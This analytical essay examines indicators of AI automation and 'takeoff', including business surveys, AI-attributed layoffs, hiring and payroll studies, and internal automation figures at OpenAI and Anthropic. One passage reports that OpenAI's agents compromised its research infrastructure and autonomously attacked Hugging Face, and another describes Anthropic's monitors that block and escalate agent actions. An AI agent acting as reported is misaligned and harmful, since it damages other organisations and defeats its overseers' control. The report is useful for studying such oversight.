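Executives' forecasts may deserve more weight than their employees' because executives decide on hiring. But many executives have barely used AI, and nobody can yet check their three-year forecasts. Workers who have tried AI on their own tasks may know something their managers don't. Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026) quotes the economist Jon Hartley on a paper with three co-authors, which found no large disruption in the labour market as a whole. But workers saw a substantial risk of displacement, especially those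 who had found from using AI that it could do key tasks in their jobs. Such answers might be an early sign of what AI can do in ordinary work, although a worker's fear of replacement doesn't show that an employer has decided to replace anyone.

A worldwide business survey by S&P Global found that AI had a net effect on employment of −5 points over the past year, after an earlier report had found a neutral or slightly positive effect. The businesses expected a smaller negative effect, −2 points, for 2026. In the Census supplement, by contrast, increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. This difference is a reason not to generalise from the American figures, though it doesn't prove that AI is reducing employment more outside the United States, because the two surveys cover different firms.

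### Do firms do what they say they will?

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Researchers can compare these forecasts directly with the results, which few possible takeoff indicators allow. The question gives the forecasts a six-month lead, which is just long enough by Gyomai and Guidetti's standard.

Early on, firms predicted their AI use well. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate matched. Goldschlag, at the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, compared expected and actual use over a longer period and found that expectations had also anticipated a change of pace. Expected use began to climb faster in August 2024, while actual use did not speed up until early 2025. An analyst watching only actual use would have noticed the acceleration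 about six months later, though such a change is easier to recognise in hindsight than when it first appears.

The supplement provides a second test, with the new wording. The table compares it with a third, using the Bureau's later figures.

| When firms answered | Using AI then | Expected to use it within six months | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to early February 2026 | 17.9% | 21.6% | 21.1%, six months later |
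| Late April to early May 2026 | 19.8% | at most about 23% | 24.6%, by early October |

In the first row, the firms' own plans were half a point too high, which was more accurate than either of two simple forecasts. Assuming no change would have given a figure more than three points too low, and extending the previous year's growth of 68% would have given about 23%.

The second row is less encouraging because firms expected AI use to keep growing but did not foresee how much faster it would grow. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), expected use never rose above 23% between December and early May. Actual use passed that level by September. It rose by 2.5 percentage points in the 22 weeks to mid-April, then by 4.8 points in the next 24 weeks.

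Undecided firms may explain why actual AI use exceeded the expected rate. During the supplement, 22% of firms said they did not know whether they would use AI in the next six months, and the expected rate counts only those that said yes. If one in ten of the undecided firms later adopted AI, actual use would be about two percentage points higher than expected. New models released after the firms answered could persuade many of them at once, and they could hardly have planned for products they had not seen. Stated plans may therefore fail to predict adoption when AI suddenly improves faster than usual, which is when a warning of takeoff would be most valuable.

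We can also infer little about a firm's plans to hand over tasks from its plans to adopt AI. An insurer that already uses AI for marketing would answer yes both before and after it automated its coverage decisions. In the supplement, firms that expected to use AI also marked the functions in which they expected to use it. If the Bureau repeats those questions, it can test whether firms predict broader use as accurately as they predicted first use. To test predictions about tasks, it would need to add a question about how many tasks the firm expects AI to take over, then ask the same firm six months later how many it did.

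## Restructurings, hiring and payrolls as evidence of replaced tasks

Layoff announcements, job advertisements and payroll files record decisions about staff rather than the beliefs and plans that managers report in surveys. Outsiders can often see these decisions within weeks. But the records rarely list which tasks were reassigned, so an analyst who notices that an insurer employs fewer adjusters still has to find out who or what now does their work.

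### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The best-known US count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that employers announce and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. AI has been a separate category since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, as Blumenfeld reports in *Challenger Report* (2026). They blamed AI for 20,992 of them, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an account of the same data by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN. The table compares 2026 so far with the same months of 2025. The 2025 figures for AI are calculated from the reported growth of 160%.

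| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | about 5% | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose by a factor of 2.6, but their share of all cuts more than quadrupled because other cuts fell by half. Government cuts dropped 92%, accounting for more than half of the decline in the total. If other cuts had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have been 11%.

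The monthly figures are too erratic to show a trend. Employers attributed more than 16 times as many cuts to AI in November as in October, and AI's share of announced cuts rose from under 3% to 28%. A few large companies can cause a jump like that. Consumer products makers announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Procter & Gamble said the same month that automation would let it reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30%. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, while Allstate was planning to shrink its staff through an AI efficiency project. Announced cuts also jumped in Ohio and Illinois, where the two companies have their headquarters.

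Procter & Gamble's target date is 2030, so an announcement like this may enter the count years before the company has automated the work, and the company could still change its plans. The count is also small next to ordinary turnover, since US employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in a typical month. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that total employment fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but unemployment also fell, to 4%. Neither figure measures how much work AI had taken over.

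### Klarna, Salesforce and Block

Individual companies sometimes reveal more. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published figures for the work as well as the staff. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and, by Klarna's estimate, as much work as 700 full-time agents do. The assistant handled tasks such as refunds, returns and questions about payments. Klarna said that customers' problems were solved in under two minutes, down from 11, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

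In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But that November Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, more than before. The company seems to have hired people for the conversations AI handled badly and left the routine ones to AI. Most of the customer service agents worked for outside contractors, so a count of Klarna's own layoffs would have missed them.

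Salesforce, a business software company, used AI agents to answer customers' technical questions and resolve support cases. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because the agents did part of the work. Salesforce explained that it was receiving fewer support cases, no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers, and had moved hundreds of people into sales and other departments. The reduction was therefore a mixture of transfers, unfilled vacancies and job losses. Salesforce also sells these agents, which is a reason to treat its account with some care.

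The cuts at Block, a US payments company, were larger and harder to interpret. In February 2026 its head, Jack Dorsey, announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, and credited AI tools with letting smaller teams do more. He did not say in the announcement which tasks AI had taken over. Block had also more than tripled its staff between 2019 and 2023, so a wish to undo its pandemic hiring might have led to similar cuts even without AI.

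Such an announcement can be tested later. If AI really had replaced the work of 40% of the staff, Block could keep its total output constant, and output per remaining employee would rise by two thirds. Output per employee would also rise if Block had simply employed too many people, but the work done by its AI systems would not grow to match. Telling the two explanations apart requires records of that work, which only Block has.

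### Too much blame and too little

Critics call it *AI washing* when an employer blames AI for job cuts it would have made anyway. Employers have a motive to do this because a company that says it is reorganising around AI sounds better run than one that says its sales are weak.

Even honest employers can't always give a single reason for layoffs. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, who attributed November's increase both to economic conditions and to companies reorganising around AI and automation. If falling profits lead an insurer to buy claims software, tasks still move to AI, but the timing depends on the insurer's profits.

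Andy Challenger also noted that the job cuts attributed to AI in November came from insurers and makers of consumer products as well as from technology companies. This makes it less likely that the companies were all exaggerating AI's role to promote their own AI products, since a soap manufacturer, for example, has none to sell. Its shareholders may still reward it for having an AI plan, though.

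Layoff counts can also miss automation altogether, because an employer that stops hiring doesn't have to announce anything and nobody loses a job. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, points out that this makes a hiring freeze politically easier than layoffs. He cites ServiceNow's finance chief, who told investors in October that greater efficiency allowed the software company to hire fewer people.

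The two errors don't cancel out, because exaggeration inflates the count mostly at large companies with shareholders to impress, whereas any company can quietly hire fewer people. If executives' enthusiasm for AI changed, the count could rise or fall sharply with no change in the tasks AI does. The Census Bureau's figures on job cuts also depend on managers' opinions.

### Interviews at 58 companies

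Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) gives some idea of how much layoff counts can miss. Its researchers held 66 anonymous interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies ranged from AI start-ups to century-old manufacturers and included law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies.

Roughly 39 of the 58 companies, about two thirds, said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described eliminating positions and laying off the people who held them. Neely writes that most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. A smaller number of companies said AI had led them to hire more.

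One company deployed an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Cases like this, where the task, the software and the effect on hiring can all be identified, are rare. Another company decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves with AI. AI did part of the analysts' work and the executives did the rest, so counting the whole job as automated would be wrong.

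Nine companies cut back on outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Contractors don't appear on their client's payroll, and many of these contractors worked abroad, so American jobs data might not show the change even if a whole task had moved to AI. The researchers think the cuts may be an early warning for countries that sell business services.

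Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly helped employees, with more rest accounting for 1%. According to Faisal, about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, while the other half improved products or created new ones. One start-up said it would have needed four times as many people without AI. Its payroll could be growing while AI did most of its work, so neither layoffs nor headcount would show how much work AI was doing.

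The researchers also classified around 100 pieces of software that employees had built with AI. About 80% automated tasks that people used to do by hand, such as updating spreadsheets, drafting meeting notes and chasing missing documents. The other 20% replaced existing software. Most of the automated tasks are only parts of jobs, so a company is unlikely to record a change in its hiring plan for each one.

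When employees keep the time AI saves them, tasks can move to AI with no effect on hiring until a manager finds out. An executive at one company found that employees were reluctant to say how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they saved walking their dogs.

The researchers chose the companies for variety, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the economy. Every company was a paying customer of Anthropic, so the sample would miss customers who had tried Claude and found it useless. That should make the effects on hiring look larger than they are elsewhere. But a company that had just replaced a department might decline to discuss it with a vendor, which would hide layoffs. The interviewees also had to guess what their hiring plans would have been without AI. The reviewers' case is stronger than the rest because there was an actual hiring plan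 before the company started using the agent.

### How hiring magnifies a change in staffing

Hiring should change before headcount does, for a simple arithmetical reason. Suppose an insurer employs 100 adjusters, 15 of whom leave voluntarily each year, and it replaces only as many as it needs.

| Adjusters needed a year later | Leave by choice | New hires | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
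| 95 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 85 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

When AI reduces the insurer's need for adjusters by 5%, hiring falls by a third. At a 15% reduction, the insurer has stopped hiring but still hasn't laid anyone off. Hiring is therefore a sensitive measure of small reductions, but once it reaches zero it can't measure further reductions.

Layoffs start where that range ends, when the need for labour falls faster than people leave, so a broad switch from unfilled vacancies to layoffs would suggest that automation had accelerated. Davidson's median takeoff implies something close to such a switch, since AI would become able to do people's tasks far faster than most staff turn over. Growth in demand could delay the switch. If the insurer sold enough more policies, it could keep all its adjusters busy on the remaining tasks.

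The magnification applies to other causes too. If higher interest rates reduced the insurer's business by 5%, hiring would also fall by a third. Workers are often less willing to resign when jobs are scarce, so the same drop in the need for labour then causes more layoffs. A fall in hiring is useful evidence about AI only if the analyst can compare jobs or tasks that AI affects with similar ones that it doesn't.

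### Matching résumés to tasks

The most detailed comparison of this kind is *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, in which Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measure AI use by firm, occupation and year from 2010 to 2023. They use résumés and job advertisements collected by the data company Revelio Labs.

The researchers first use résumés to find the employees at each firm who build AI systems. A language model then extracts descriptions of what those systems do. For example, one JPMorgan developer's résumé described models for predicting credit risk. The researchers compare the wording of each description with the task descriptions in O\*NET. The closest match for the credit models was a credit analyst's task, preparing reports on the risk of lending money.

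There are about 1.3 million AI applications in the data. A task counts as exposed to an application if their similarity score is in the top 5% of all pairs. Hampole and colleagues then calculate:

Task exposure = share of the firm's AI applications that match the task × log(1 + N)

Here *N* is the amount of AI work the firm does. Suppose an insurer has 20 AI developers with one application each, and five of those applications match the task of examining claim forms. The share is 0.25 and the logarithm of 21 is about 3.04, so the exposure is 0.76. With 200 developers and 50 matches, the share would be the same but the exposure would rise only to 1.33, because the logarithm makes each additional developer count for less.

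This kind of exposure varies between firms, whereas the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues give an occupation the same score at every employer. If one insurer builds AI to read claim forms and another builds it to set prices, they will have different exposed tasks, even if both employ the same kinds of people.

To check the measure, the researchers compared the AI use implied by résumés with answers to the Census Bureau's survey and found a correlation of about 0.9 across combinations of industry and firm size. However, the method misses firms that buy AI from outside. In another survey that the paper cites, 49% of intensive AI users did AI research and development in-house, or 77% when weighted by employment.

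### Strong effects on tasks, small effects on jobs

When a task became more exposed at a firm, the firm's later job advertisements were less likely to mention the skills that go with it. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure reduced relative demand for those skills by 2%. The strictest version of the analysis compares two tasks in the same occupation, at the same firm, in the same year, adjusting for economy-wide changes in demand for each task. Higher interest rates or a bad year for the firm would affect both tasks, so they can't easily explain the difference.

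Whether the occupation then shrinks depends on how AI's effects are spread over its tasks. Two insurers might each use AI that saves a fifth of each adjuster's time. At one, AI takes over all the data entry, and the adjusters spend the saved time on interviews and disputed claims. At the other, AI speeds up every task a little, so the adjusters have no neglected task to move to. Hampole and colleagues therefore measure both the average exposure of an occupation's tasks and how concentrated that exposure is in a few of them.

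| Comparison | Estimated effect over five years |
|---|---|
| Average exposure one standard deviation higher | Occupation's share of the firm's staff falls 14.5% |
| Concentration one standard deviation higher | Occupation's share of the firm's staff rises 7.5% |
| Highly exposed, well-paid jobs against the least exposed, within firms | 3.1% fewer jobs |
| The same jobs, including the growth of firms that adopt AI | Slightly larger share of all jobs |

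The last row differs from the one above it because firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed many people in exposed occupations. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, but still less than 2% of their employment share over five years. AI did hardly any of food preparation workers' tasks, but they also lost share because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly. Overall, exposure to AI explained about 14% of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment grew.

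Firms don't adopt AI at random, so the researchers needed something that made adoption easier for some firms than for others. They used the universities from which each firm had hired in the past. If those universities began to produce more AI graduates, the firm could recruit AI developers more easily. This method works only if the extra graduates affected the firm's staffing solely through AI. A university that expanded its AI courses may also have improved its statistics or engineering courses, which would have helped the same firms in other ways.

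The data end in 2023, before generative AI was common at work. AI then usually meant a system built for one narrow job, such as detecting fraud, which left workers plenty of other tasks. A general-purpose agent can take on many of an occupation's tasks at once. That would raise average exposure and reduce concentration, and by these estimates both changes reduce employment. The small overall effect up to 2023 is therefore only weak evidence that the effect will be small in 2027.

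How many of a single job's tasks AI does may be a better indicator of takeoff than how many tasks it does across the economy. Bonney and colleagues found that job cuts went with AI use in many business functions, which fits this, although they measured functions and not tasks. Job advertisements would be convenient for spotting the first signs because they are public and new ones appear every day. They would be less useful later, because a firm that stops hiring also stops advertising, so the evidence on its tasks would disappear just as the effect became large.

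### Young workers in payroll records

Reduced hiring mostly hurts people looking for a first job. In the Stanford study *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked millions of US workers through monthly payroll records from ADP. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones, after controlling for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

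The study also used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate automation from augmentation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude's users mostly automated tasks, but there was no similar fall where they mostly used it for augmentation. Pay hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if employers had given beginners' routine work to AI and kept experienced workers.

Critics object that the decline began too soon for AI to have caused it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and few firms can have reorganised their work around it within months. Interest rates were rising quickly at the time, technology companies were recovering from a hiring spree, and a change in US tax rules had made software development more expensive. All three would have hurt young programmers, who are highly exposed to AI and whose numbers firms can easily cut by hiring less.

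Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the result holds when they exclude technology firms or computing occupations. They also control for firm-wide changes, which accounts for a firm that cuts all its hiring when borrowing gets expensive, but not fully for one that cancels new software projects and keeps its accountants. The objection about timing is strongest for the early part of the decline, and it weakens with each year that the gap persists and AI use grows.

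Another objection is that graduates' prospects were getting worse anyway. According to a summary by All4Ed (2026), a US education group, Cline and Kaymak at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that the unemployment gap between young college graduates and young people with only a high school diploma had narrowed to its lowest level since the late 1970s. The main cause was a decades-long fall in the rate at which graduates find jobs, which began before the pandemic and AI. This is a good reason to distrust any claim based on graduate unemployment alone. It is a weaker objection to the payroll study, because a slow decline over decades doesn't explain why exposed and less exposed occupations diverged after 2022.

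Evidence from 2026 is consistent with the study. Anthropic's Peter McCrory wrote in a July essay that hiring of young workers in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). Data published in September suggest that some graduates, especially in computer science, faced a job market as hard as in a major recession (described in Palmer, 2026, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*).

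As in McCrory's earlier work with Massenkoff, unemployment had not risen more in exposed jobs, but that is compatible with slower hiring. US statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a computer science graduate who has never worked as a programmer isn't counted as an unemployed programmer. Even a severe freeze on hiring new entrants would therefore barely show up in unemployment by occupation.

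An occupation's total employment can also hide a fall among young workers. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation and their number falls by 13%, total employment falls by only about 1% if the number of older workers stays the same. This may be why Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no detectable effect on employment when they compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They also found that real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023, but the payroll study's flat pay figures don't support this.

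The reported wage effect was largest for service workers and the lowest-paid quarter of workers, and absent among top earners. This is odd for a technology used so heavily by programmers and analysts. Low-paid workers had unusually large raises just after the pandemic, and the end of that boom could explain at least part of the slowdown in their wage growth.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest estimate of jobs that employers never created comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The report projects the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment forward and compares it with actual employment (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). There were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend of about 33.4 million. White-collar employment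 had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

The report says employers never hired the missing workers. Challenger's count is consistent with that, because employers have attributed only 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023. Even if all of them were white-collar jobs, they would make up a seventh of the shortfall.

But the 1.5 million shortfall depends on the assumed trend. It would disappear entirely if factors unrelated to AI had slowed white-collar employment growth by about two thirds of a percentage point a year after 2019. The report lists higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring as possible contributors.

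The April 2023 peak favours those explanations for the start of the decline. Even in the winter of 2023–24, only about 5% of firms were using AI by the Census Bureau's definition at the time. So few users probably could not have turned white-collar growth negative nationwide. AI could still have prevented a recovery later, when far more firms were using it.

The report's figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use a lot of AI, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it had barely changed. Higher interest rates should affect both those industries and the broader economy, though perhaps not equally, and the industries that use a lot of AI also did much of the pandemic hiring. The comparison would be more convincing if it tracked entry-level advertisements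 for automated and unautomated tasks within the same firms, as Hampole and colleagues did for earlier AI.

### Which moved first

Few cases give dates for the tasks, the hiring and the headcount. The table puts together those that give at least two.

| Case | Tasks | Hiring | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | AI assistant took over most chats in early 2024 | General hiring freeze in late 2023 | Fell during 2024 as people left |
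| Salesforce | AI agent began answering customers in late 2024 | Stopped filling support vacancies by September 2025 | Support staff down to about 5,000 by September 2025 |
| Document reviewers | Agent deployed | Planned hires cut by over 90% afterwards | – |
| Procter & Gamble | Automation planned up to 2030 | – | Reduction announced in November 2026 |
| US white-collar jobs | About 5% of firms used AI in winter 2023–24 | Fewer entry-level advertisements in the year to June 2026 | Peaked in April 2023 |

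At Salesforce and at the company with the document reviewers, AI took over tasks first, then the employer hired fewer people, and headcount fell later, if at all. This is the order that the arithmetic suggests. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) also found that junior roles became a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring while the hours worked by AI agents were growing rapidly.

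Klarna stopped hiring before it knew how well its AI assistant would perform, because its CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, already expected AI to do the work. Procter & Gamble announced job cuts before automating the tasks involved. Hiring can therefore fall before AI takes over any tasks, because employers expect AI to improve. If many employers cut hiring after an impressive new model came out, an analyst could mistake a change in their expectations for a change in how work gets done.

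In the reviewers' case, the delay between the agent's arrival and the new hiring plan could have been as short as one planning round. The Salesforce sequence took less than a year. Hampole and colleagues measured job changes over five years, which is too coarse to measure a delay in months. Each interval comes from a different kind of measurement, so averaging them would mean little.

Payroll companies already have monthly employment records by age and occupation. To establish the order of events, researchers would need to link these records to the month when each employer began routinely having AI do a given task. With a few hundred such dates, they could check whether hiring usually fell afterwards, how many months later it fell, and how often employers had stopped hiring based on a forecast.

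## Task automation inside AI companies

AI companies could supply many of those dates, because their technical staff do much of their work through AI tools that log it. These companies also matter more for takeoff than other employers, because the tasks they automate help build the next model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how far they had automated these tasks.

### A task list for AI research

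O\*NET is too coarse to track AI research. It divides the work of computer and information research scientists, the closest occupation, into 15 tasks. The first, analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI engineer does.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list of more than 60 tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. The running phase includes watching a training run for problems and keeping large chip clusters working. Epoch split a task wherever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. These splits are useful for an early indicator because a broad task like "do an experiment" could look half automated for years while AI did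 all of the coding and none of the judging.

Epoch also rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | AI's part | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everything |
| 1 (marginal) | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives the work and reviews all of it |
| 3 (collaborates) | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
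| 4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves |
| 5 (autonomous) | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

Ratings 2 and 3 are augmentation and 5 is automation. Work rated 4 is automation only if supervising it takes little time.

Epoch concedes that the ratings are subjective and that nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over to set off an intelligence explosion. Some tasks, such as writing memos for other researchers, may never need automating because AI agents might share results in other ways. If AI research became very different from what people do now, a list based on today's workflows could miss most of the change.

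### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic has applied Epoch's scale to its own research, using a method described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the rating.

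In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). More than 90% of the work in August had a rating of at least 3, and none had a 5.

This is the closest published figure to a share of research tasks that have moved to AI. The rise looks less explosive when measured by the share of work that AI *doesn't* lead, which fell from about 99% to 74% in six months. At that rate, it would halve roughly every 14 months, while Davidson's median takeoff requires a halving about every 12 months. The two figures aren't equivalent, because Davidson counted tasks across the whole economy that AI could readily do alone, and a single interval can't show whether the pace is increasing. But 14 months is fast enough that the next few readings deserve attention.

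The rise could also be partly an effect of the rating scale. If most tasks were just short of a 4 in the spring, one better model could have raised a quarter of them to a 4 without saving researchers much time. The five-task insurance claim example showed a similar jump. Claude also grades Claude's work, and a new grader might give higher scores than the last one for the same work. Relabelling old samples with the new grader would reveal that, as it did for Anthropic's chat data.

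Even if supervision took no time and every freed researcher moved to the remaining tasks, automating 26% of the work would make research about 1.35 times as fast when the elasticity *s* is zero. Limits on computing power could reduce this speedup.

### Five other measures of automation

In their March 2026 paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues proposed several measures of AI research automation that rely less on people's ratings of individual tasks. The third column below gives reasons why each measure might change even if automation has not increased.

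| Measure | Sign of more automation | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Fewer hours writing code, more hours directing and checking agents | A growing company needs more coordination |
| Headcount | Fewer researchers for the same amount of research | The company is short of money |
| Use of computing power | Agents doing research use more of it | The agents have become more wasteful |
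| Capital's share of spending | Chips take more of the research budget and wages less | Training runs have become larger |
| Permissions given to AI | Agents may change code or start experiments without approval | Managers have become careless |

Headcount is currently the least useful of these measures. Anthropic's staff tripled in a year while Claude took over more and more of the work, so anyone judging by headcount alone would have wrongly inferred that automation was declining.

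OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some idea of how much computing power its researchers use. By mid-August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was more than $7,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to more than $150,000, as much as a good salary in many professions. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, so these figures would overstate capital's share of its research spending.

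Permissions are harder to inflate for publicity, because a company that lets agents act unchecked bears the consequences of what they do. OpenAI discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and Fortune (2026) describes an autonomous cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. In response, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service in which it trained its models, then restored it with many more restrictions. A measure of permissions should therefore be able to fall as well as rise.

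The same episode shows how total computing power can hide such changes. In August OpenAI further restricted its Astra model. The following week, computing power for Astra-class training fell by 59.2%, but researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

Anthropic's oversight figures suggest that people now rarely approve individual agent actions. Its monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. According to 凤凰网, a second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer. This is a sign of extensive delegation, although many of the decisions checked in August must have been as minor as opening a file.

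### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI's best-known figure is that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked, so the ratio at least tripled over the summer. It then nearly doubled again within about three months, to a reported 5.7 in November.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch's six phases. In January the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were producing more in every phase, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the output.

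That fraction is a share of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, and tokens are a poor measure of planning. An agent may need 50,000 tokens to write a test program and 50 to recommend cancelling a project, so a small share of tokens can have a large influence on decisions. OpenAI states directly that people set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system, which is better evidence that people still do the planning.

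Technical support is the clearest case in OpenAI's data of work moving from people to AI. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. These figures track how often staff sought help from other people, which AI usage records normally don't.

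Agents' success rates also rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths, measured by how long a person would need. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so many of those tasks were closer to augmentation than automation. OpenAI still believes it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

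The intervention figure has two weaknesses as an indicator. It averages over six months in which the models were changing quickly, so the newest model may have needed less help than the figure suggests. It also counts a one-line correction the same as an hour spent rescuing a failing task. Minutes of human time per successful task, reported monthly, would be far more informative. The success rates cover only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, which are probably the easiest to check and to automate.

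### Anthropic's workforce in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, when AI agents did much less than they did a year later, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before, and being 50% more productive with it, up from 20%. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Respondents estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it.

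The usage records are more reliable than the survey answers, because the respondents weren't anonymous, about half of them had volunteered through internal messages, and they had to remember how they worked a year earlier. Between February and August 2025, Claude's longest run of actions without human input in a session rose from an average of 9.8 actions to 21.2, and people's messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

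The October 2026 study by Wilmers and colleagues covers all of Anthropic and relies less on opinion. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese financial report, the researchers combined employment records, AI usage logs, output figures, calendars and hiring scorecards with surveys and 17 long interviews. By August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisation.

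Output also rose. Engineers made 5.1 times as many *commits* (saved batches of code changes) as in December 2025. Sales staff closed more deals per person, and lawyers processed more contracts.

To find out whether agents had caused the increase in code, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters added much more code after they started using agents, and engineers deleted or reverted the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But engineers chose when to adopt. Someone about to build a large new system has a good reason to start using agents then, and would have written more code anyway. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The 74 non-adopters may also be an odd comparison group, since people who avoid agents at Anthropic probably do unusual work.

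As agents multiplied, people's attention became scarce. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The idle agents cost Anthropic little, but even an infinitely fast model would shorten the sessions by only about a fifth if people took as long to respond as before.

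Engineers and researchers can't keep up with their AI agents' output by reading faster. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites a study's estimates of how long one person would take to read a week of their agents' output: 12 hours for marketing staff, 43 for finance staff, and 424 for engineers and researchers. A week has only 168 hours. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, the output for engineers and researchers comes to more than six million words.

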